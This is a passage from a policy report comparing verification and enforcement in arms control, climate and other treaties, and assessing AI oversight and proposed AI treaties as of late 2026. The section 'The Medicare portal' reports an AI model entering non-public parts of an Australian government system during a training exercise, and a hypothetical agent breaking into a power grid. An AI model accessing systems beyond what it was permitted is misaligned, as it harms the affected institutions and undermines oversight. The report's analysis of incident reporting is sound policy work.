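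The secretariat hopes to reach 80 largely by making fewer visits. It is also grouping countries. In May 2026, experts reviewed Burkina Faso, Malawi, Niger and Rwanda at one meeting in Kigali. The EU and its 27 member states share a target, so reviewers now check progress towards it once instead of 28 times (UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports*, 2025). These are sensible ways to save effort, but reviewers who stay in Bonn have less chance to question the officials who collected the data.

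The Paris experience suggests that international review can become slow and superficial as it grows, especially when it depends on borrowed experts, but it is weak evidence that all international review must. The Ozone Secretariat can handle figures from 198 members every year because it compares a few numbers with fixed limits, while Paris reviewers have to interpret long reports on targets that each country defined differently. An AI treaty that required experts to assess each country's safety policies would face the same difficulty as Paris, and a review published a year late might describe systems that developers had already replaced.

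Countries must submit their second biennial reports by 31 December 2026. As of June, none had submitted a complete report, and the secretariat's tentative plan for 2027 allowed for reviewing 70.

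## How the treaties compare

Of the twelve arrangements described so far, only Euratom gives a body above the state nearly all the work of checking compliance, while the others divide that work. In the table, "members" means governments deciding together, in a council or a full meeting, and "each state" means every government decides for itself. "Global" and "regional" refer to an international body's own staff or inspectors.

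| Regime | Detailed rules | Licences and records | Data | Inspection | Judgement | Response to a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear safeguards | Members | National | National, global | Global | Members | Security Council, other states |
| Euratom | Regional | National, regional | Regional | Regional, global | Regional | Regional |
| Argentina and Brazil | Both states | National, regional | National, regional | Regional, global | Both states, IAEA members | The other state, Security Council |
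| Chemical weapons | Members, national | National | National | Global | Members | National for firms; members and Security Council for states |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | Members | None | Global, national | Global | Each state | Members, Security Council |
| INF and New START | Both states | Each state | Both states | The other state | Each state | The other state |
| Biological weapons | National | National | National | Nobody | Each state | National for people; Security Council for states |
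| Aviation | Members | National | National | National for airlines; global for regulators | Global, other states | Other states, EU |
| Shipping | Members | National | National, regional | Port states for ships; other members for flag states | Port states | Port states |
| Money laundering | Members, national | National | National | National for banks; other members for governments | Members | Members, foreign banks |
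| Ozone | Members | National | National | National | Members | National for firms; members for states |
| Climate (Paris) | Members; each state for its target | National | National | Experts from other states | Committee, on reporting only | Nobody |

National authorities issue the licences in every regime that requires them. Euratom and ABACC also keep accounts of nuclear material, but neither decides who may run a reactor. Inspection varies much more. Inspectors may come from an international agency such as the IAEA, a neighbouring country, a rival's armed forces or a port authority. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

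Governments are more willing to let international bodies inspect than to let them judge the results. The IAEA and the OPCW send their own staff into plants, but councils of governments decide what the findings mean. ICAO's auditors can score a regulator without asking other governments, though no one has to act on a low score. Outside Euratom, nearly every serious penalty comes from states, which ban airlines, detain ships, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. The international bodies impose milder penalties, such as withdrawing voting rights or technical help.

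Many treaties do not mention punishment. Koremenos (2012), in *What's Left Out and Why?*, randomly sampled 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection and found formal punishment provisions in 77 (33 per cent), including only 8 of the 47 security agreements. In most cases the members, or a body the agreement set up, carry out the punishment. The NPT has no such clause, and Koremenos thinks its members left it out on purpose, on the understanding that a state that broke the treaty could still expect consequences. Her count also suggests that a clause can be a poor guide to whether members punish violations. She counts the Biological Weapons Convention as having a punishment provision because members can complain to the Security Council, but not the Montreal Protocol, even though its members restricted Russia's exports.

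### The Uppsala counts

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days using it to look for lessons for AI, according to the centre's *AMC Data*, and the centre published several of the results by September. Professionals and students produced these results quickly, but the database covers far more treaties than the table above.

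*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, and a study by Andersson Sundén and colleagues both use a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking something, so a treaty with several kinds of inspection counts several times. For each mechanism, the database records whether the treaty has two parties or more than two, who inspects, how much access the inspectors get, and what the check is for, such as confirming a first declaration or answering a challenge. The inspectors can be the parties themselves, a body the treaty created, or an existing body the treaty uses.

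Of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties, 58 (95 per cent) are party-on-party. Of the 38 in multilateral treaties, 53 per cent are party-on-party and the rest use an international body, either one created by the treaty (26 per cent) or an existing one (21 per cent). Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of organising mutual inspection among many countries. A treaty with 193 members has 18,528 pairs of states, and few governments would want to negotiate visits pair by pair. Members of some multilateral treaties have still inspected one another, as they did under the European treaty on conventional forces.

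International bodies are also responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they have only 21 of the 99 mechanisms. These figures count provisions in treaties, not inspections that took place. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are adversaries. They may be right, but bilateral treaties that give each side a yearly quota of inspections also have less need of challenges.

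Chennery and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues say 33. Neither explains the difference, but both report 95 per cent for bilateral treaties, so it probably matters little.

A bigger limitation is that the counts record only what governments agreed to, not what happened afterwards. A procedure that exposed a violation counts the same as one that nobody used. The 95 per cent figure shows that two rivals seldom invite a third party to inspect them, but not that a third party would have inspected them less effectively.

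The 99 mechanisms also come only from treaties that have verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent provide for no oversight, not even a right to consult. New agreements with verification peaked at 17 in the 1990s, followed by none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The article describes this as the decline of independent inspection, but its examples include the INF Treaty and START, under which each side used its own inspectors to check the other.

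### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

*Trust but Quantify*, by another Uppsala team (Wan, Miars and colleagues), gives 31 agreements a verification score from 0 to 100. The score combines the number of mechanisms, how much inspectors can see, whether they are independent, whether an inspection starts automatically or a state can delay or reject it, what the treaty provides on national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

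Treaties on high-risk weapons scored an average of 14 points higher than treaties on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored 36, above the average for high-risk weapons. START (59), New START (57), the INF Treaty (54) and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (49) scored highest.

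The team attributes the high scores of the American–Soviet treaties to political symmetry. Each government wanted to inspect the other and was strong enough to insist on it. This fits the history, but the scoring also favours such treaties. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2, while the inspectors' independence counts for less because the team regards it as institutional architecture. A long bilateral treaty with many kinds of visit therefore scores well, and an international inspectorate gains few points for neutrality. The team's online tool lets users change the weights, which is sensible because no set of weights is obviously right.

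### Whether treaties change what states do

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in the journal PNAS of research on whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier, Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

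Most treaties failed to produce their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance were the exception and consistently had good results. It reports no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour.

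The reviewers then compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier defines it as the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority will impose a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better.

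Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. The evidence is too thin for such a firm conclusion about arms control. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the INF Treaty and New START, which had some of the most thorough inspections. Because it treats oversight as a single category, it also can't show whether inspectors who enter a plant achieve more than a committee that reads reports. And an average for a whole field can hide successes, such as the Montreal Protocol among environmental treaties.

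More recent research also suggests that a maritime treaty can work if states enforce it. Global Fishing Watch's *Study finds global treaty curbing illegal fishing* describes a Stanford University study of an agreement under which countries inspect foreign fishing vessels in port. The study found that the agreement had made inspections harder to avoid, but warned that countries were applying different standards to their own fleets.

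### Who joins in the first place

A more basic problem for studies of treaty effects is that governments choose which treaties to join. A government that already intends to behave well has little to lose by joining, so members may behave better than non-members even if the treaty changes nothing. In 1996 the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that compliance is often high because treaties require little of their members.

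Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for things such as imports. Beth Simmons, a political scientist, found in 2000 that countries that had accepted it were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose such restrictions. But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the Fund encourages countries to accept the article once they have removed their restrictions. In her data, the share of accepting countries that had restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent shortly before they accepted. After adjusting for the unmeasured reasons that countries accept, she concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

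Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract well-behaved countries and still hold them to their promises later. They also disputed von Stein's statistical assumptions and argued that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of results.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the same problem for the NPT in 2016. They used a country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to join, then compared similar countries inside and outside the treaty. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, reports their finding that members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons each year, compared with 6.65 per cent for non-members. Only a large unmeasured difference between the two groups could reverse this result,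 but such a difference could exist because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, 6 linked the treaty to less proliferation and 7 had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

Selection usually makes a treaty look better than it is, which makes the Hoffman review's findings more discouraging. But selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards. States may also insist on the strictest inspections where they most expect cheating, and a simple comparison would then make strict inspection look useless.

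### What seems to decide the division

The cases suggest why governments divided the work as they did, although the statistics don't show which division is best. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that who monitors a treaty depends on whether the victims of a breach can detect it easily and whether their governments share their interests. An exporter whose goods meet an illegal trade barrier notices immediately and can complain to its government. The World Trade Organization therefore needs no inspectors and acts only when a state files a complaint. The likely victims of a secret nuclear weapons programme would probably not notice it until too late, which gives NPT members a reason to pay for an inspectorate.

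Dai's point about victims is part of a broader question of whether anyone can see the evidence from outside the country. Outsiders can check for large nuclear explosions, CFC emissions and unsafe ships in port without the suspect government's permission, but they need on-site inspectors to count the warheads inside a missile.

The number of sites also matters. Two countries can check each other's missile bases with a small quota of visits. The OPCW has thousands of industrial sites to cover, so it has to rely on national declarations and inspect only a sample. In aviation, the international body checks only the national regulators.

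Who needs to check compliance depends on who is likely to violate the treaty. National authorities may be enough when the main worry is that companies will break the rules, but not when it is that the government itself will. Where the usual problem is a weak or negligent government, as in aviation, auditing that government may be enough.

Secrecy limits how much access a government will give international inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors from their main enemy because each got as much access as it gave. A government that admits international inspectors gets no such access in return. Secrecy was an issue both at Brazil's enrichment plant and when the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol.

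These conditions can conflict. A biological weapons programme is likely to belong to a government, which is a good reason to have outside inspectors. But it could be hidden in any of a great many laboratories, whose owners have valuable secrets. Governments chose to have no inspectors for the biological weapons treaty. For this reason, Dai warns against simply copying nuclear and chemical treaty inspections into other regimes, where governments may have much less interest in making them work.

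## Oversight of AI at the end of 2026

AI has no counterpart to the IAEA or the OPCW. An AI treaty would have to build on national and European regulators, a human rights convention that is not yet in force, a network of government testing institutes, and a new channel between the United States and China.

### A convention waiting for ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes it as the only binding international treaty on AI, but it does not yet bind anyone.

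A country that joins the Council of Europe's AI convention must adopt laws or other measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harm by AI. These measures can be stricter where the harm is more likely or more severe, under Article 1 of the text published by the Council of the EU. The country must also manage the risks of AI systems and give people a way to complain.

Each member of the Council of Europe's AI convention has to set up or choose an independent domestic body, possibly an existing data protection office, to oversee compliance. Governments meet in a Conference of the Parties and report to it within two years of joining, then periodically. The Conference can discuss the reports, recommend how to interpret the convention and help settle disputes. It has no inspectors and cannot penalise anyone, so the convention resembles the Paris Agreement without the teams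 of expert reviewers.

The Council of Europe's AI convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects their national security, although that work must still respect international law. It also leaves out research and development before release, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Members can choose how to deal with companies. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to them, the EU will do so through its own AI law, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". A treaty on frontier AI would probably have to cover large training runs and military projects, both of which the convention largely exempts.

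By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. It therefore needs at least four more ratifications, and three of those must come from member states because the EU is not one.

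### Brussels and the national regulators

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. If a Spanish company built a recruitment tool on an American language model, Spanish officials would check the tool, while the AI Office would deal with the American developer. If that developer built and sold the tool itself, the AI Office could supervise both the model and the tool. The split avoids having 27 governments test the same model, which few of them could afford to do well.

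The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out these duties, though Meta refused. Under the code, a developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025).

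Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can therefore act against a company directly, as Euratom does. But the Act's rules on models give it access by technical means and do not mention entering a developer's offices or data centres.

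Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In 2025 the AI Office had a little over 125 staff, many of whom worked on research funding and industrial policy. Many national governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay, and a later law, Regulation 2026/1744, revised several of the Act's dates, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

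The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses, and it applies to a model mainly when a company offers it in the EU. A developer that trained a system in Texas and used it only there would have few obligations under the Act.

### Who can enter, test and sanction

Outside the EU, few officials can make a developer hand over a frontier model for testing. The table covers only powers that apply specifically to AI developers, not the other powers that police, tax and data protection officials have.

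| Jurisdiction | Enter premises | Test without the developer's consent | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU (AI Office, for models) | No express power | Yes | Fines, withdrawal of the model |
| United States (federal) | No | No | Export controls |
| California; New York from January 2027 | No | No | Civil penalties |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, for services offered to the public | Fines, suspension of the service |
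| United Kingdom | No | No | None specific to frontier AI |

The main American testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from July 2026, stresses that these agreements are voluntary and that CAISI cannot stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for assessing models' ability to attack computer networks. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but this too is voluntary. Also in June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while they put the order into effect, which meant that other governments could learn little from its work.

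According to the Asia Society, the federal government used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, over fears that adversaries could get around the model's safeguards. Export controls let a government act quickly against a model it already worries about, but they don't give it a routine way to identify models that warrant concern.

Several states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). That is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start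 of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). All three laws rely on what developers report or auditors find, and none creates a state inspectorate.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike the INF Treaty's resident inspectors, they would work for the company's own government. Any of the three would bring the United States much closer to having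 a national authority for an AI treaty.

China already regulates AI services before they launch. Under rules from 2023, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a chatbot to the public. Officials can inspect the service, demand details of its training data and suspend it. Much of the testing concerns political content. The rules do not apply to models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. The Asia Society finds that responsibility for frontier AI is scattered across ministries, security services and technical networks, and that China "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". China may therefore be better placed than the United States to order a company to stop, but no better at judging when such an order is needed.

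Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has tested many leading models, but it depends on developers for access. Britain's data protection regulator can inspect premises with a warrant and impose large fines, but only for misuse of personal data.

### The institutes' network

In November 2024 ten governments' testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

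Members have jointly tested whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. This is useful groundwork for a treaty, because a limit on hacking ability would be unenforceable if a Japanese and an American laboratory could not agree on whether a model is good at hacking. The IAEA and the OPCW both had to develop common measurement methods for the same reason.

The network is not based on a treaty, and it has no inspectors and no right to demand a model or see a member's confidential results. It has no Chinese member. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has expertise but little authority, according to the Asia Society.

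### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American president. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalist diplomats and White House officials, rather than the bodies that understood frontier models, ran the talks.

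The two governments tried again in September 2026, discussing AI during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) counts this as the first dialogue under that mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had agreed with Vice-Premier He Lifeng on an emergency hotline for AI incidents. Bessent wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

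Trump and Xi approved the plan at their Washington summit later that month, and both governments confirmed it on 26 September (Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They would hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and open a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November.

The United States and China want different things from their AI dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

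In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, and Trump opposed global AI rules on the same trip (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

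Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but he described no way to check it. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's.

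It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place in November. On the 24th, five days after the leaders met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is also mostly undefined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who would staff it, which incidents they would report, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American power grid by accident, for example, a prompt call from Beijing might prevent retaliation, but only if American officials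 had reason to believe it. The channel could support a treaty by making such calls routine, but it does not verify anything.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence the model had reached records tied to individual patients. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

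None of the AI rules described above clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. Under California's law, incident reports go to a state office, and the definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so this breach probably did not qualify. Under the EU's rules, reports go to the AI Office and to European governments. The US–China channel does not include Australia. The institutes' network includes both Australia and the United States, but it imposes no duty to report.

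A treaty could require states to notify each other of AI incidents. The nearest model is the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state to notify other states, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident that could affect them. A similar duty for AI would need a lower threshold, because Australia needed to know about the Medicare breach even though it did little harm. One option is to require notice whenever an AI system enters a foreign computer system without permission, and to reserve urgent alerts for intrusions into systems such as hospitals, power grids and weapons.

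The deadline would matter as much as the threshold. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. A company that did not notice a June breach until September could meet that deadline and still leave the victim uninformed for three months. The treaty would therefore have to require developers to monitor their agents, including during training and internal tests. The Framework Convention largely exempts such work, although this breach happened during it.

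Someone would have to decide who warns the affected government. The company could do it directly, which is fastest, and copy its own national authority, which could then check that the warning was complete. The company should also have to keep its logs and share the relevant ones. Australian officials could compare OpenAI's account with their own server records only if those records still existed three months later.

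Such a duty would work best for accidents at companies whose governments wanted the accidents reported. If the AI system that entered the portal had belonged to an intelligence agency, its government would have had strong reasons not to report the intrusion, and Australia would have had to find it itself.

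## How proposed AI treaties would divide the work

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several treaties on frontier AI. Nearly all would restrict large training runs, but they differ on how much of the checking a country may do itself. International inspectors would probably never enter an American data centre under one proposal, while another would have Chinese inspectors work inside American data centres and let them stop a training run by refusing to sign a form.

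### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and normally leave oversight of companies to their own governments. It would write standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

The national regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train large models at all, and another for each model above a threshold of training compute (Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP). Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models. Much of the daily monitoring would therefore fall to private companies reporting to their own government.

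A company that broke the rules would face penalties at home and could lose its licence. If a country had no certificate, members would ban imports of products whose supply chains included its AI, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so that governments would punish an uncertified country by default and would have to change the rules to avoid doing so. They admit that the arrangement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

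The chip ban looks more practical than the import ban. Few companies make advanced chips, and customs officers can recognise them in a shipment. But they couldn't tell by looking at an imported car whether a foreign model had written some of its software. Importers would have to keep records of the models used to make each product, and customs officers would have to trust those records.

Some countries could not afford a competent AI regulator. The IAIO would monitor companies for any of these governments that asked, but the government would still punish violations itself. This would save the country money and might make its certificate more convincing. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who compared IAEA inspections to those of a lift company and pointed out that a notice saying the owner had checked the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

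International inspectors would mostly visit companies in countries with few AI companies, while the leading AI powers would inspect their own. Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect that international inspections of the most advanced laboratories would spread those laboratories' secrets. They also limit the plan to civilian AI, so an army or intelligence service could train a model of any size without breaking the IAIO's standards.

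### Testing institutes as judges

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that gives AI safety institutes the central role. They call it conditional because it would stop a training run only if the institutes found the risk unacceptable. It would cover both military and civilian models.

The institutes would set the training threshold and revise it as methods improved. Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

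Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during training, sometimes with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management, work that usually involves less sensitive information. Cloud companies would report how much computing each customer used. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution might carry out inspections, because governments would trust it more than they trust each other. Each state would be responsible for pausing a dangerous training run on its own territory.

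Each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, because the testers need security clearance. American officials would then test American models, Chinese officials would test Chinese ones, and everyone else would have to accept the results. If an institute decided a model was too dangerous, its government would have to stop the company, and the proposal includes no penalty for a government that refused. American testing is still voluntary, so the United States would need a new law before it could carry out the treaty.

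Honest institutes could also disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon if it cannot answer hard test questions about viruses, but is not necessarily dangerous if it can. An IAEA inspector can measure how much plutonium is missing, but an AI tester would often have to rely on judgement. Scholefield and colleagues would partly address this by letting institutes demand a *safety case*, in which the developer has to show that the risk is low enough.

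### Chips as the reward

The conditional treaty lacks a penalty, which is central to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes four institutions that governments could build in stages, beginning with national regulators. Developers would notify their regulator of large training runs and might later need its approval in advance. The largest data centres would report their usage to auditors.

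An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and check compliance. At first it would compare companies' published promises with what they did and monitor some chips remotely, and later it might visit data centres. The agency would check companies and their facilities, while the IAIO would mainly check regulators, although Belfield regards the difference as a matter of degree.

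His third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join. Members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. They would keep a registry of these chips, which could start with reports from six companies, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Auditors would check a random sample. The chips could also respond to a coded signal, and the response would take slightly longer if someone had moved the chip to another continent.

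A country that lost access would keep the chips it had, but Belfield argues that these go out of date in a few years or even months. The penalty would therefore do little to stop a training run already under way, but it would hamper later ones much more. Its effect would also depend on how well the members controlled the chip supply. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, which already makes some AI chips of its own. In that case China, the country that most worries Washington, would have no international inspectors and would be increasingly able to do without imported chips.

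Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at well-guarded sites. Other researchers would have an international laboratory train them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Tolga Bilge proposes to reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and to ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a multinational consortium for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A monopoly would make violations easier to define, since any large run elsewhere would be illegal. But somebody would still have to check the laboratory, and Scholefield and colleagues decline to exempt such a laboratory from their treaty.

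### Two governments with a veto

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, and believe nobody yet knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, and smaller ones would face no oversight. People could keep using existing models.

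An Executive Council would govern the treaty. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. A technical body would keep the records and coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to put it in a declared facility. The member would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Private companies could still own the chips.

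At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun a declared computation to check that the operator had described it truthfully. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval at the site before any run that needed permission. A French company would therefore need American and Chinese consent to train a fairly modest model in Paris.

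The MIRI draft would also have the technical body pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China so that each could reach its own conclusions. Other members would therefore be sending details of their AI industries to their two strongest competitors. Scher and colleagues cite INFCIRC/153 as a precedent for protecting confidential information, but that document forbids the IAEA to give safeguards information to any state.

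Any member could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but stopping an inspection under that convention takes 31 votes. In the MIRI draft, a single Council member could stop one, and nothing prevents the accused state from voting. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, or China one in Guizhou. Each would still have its own intelligence services, which members would promise not to obstruct.

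If the Council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack. Scher and colleagues mention the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards, so the example does not show that force and inspection work well together.

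The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴) in four years, only just enough to need permission. National governments would enforce the research ban, while American and Chinese officials would interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations.

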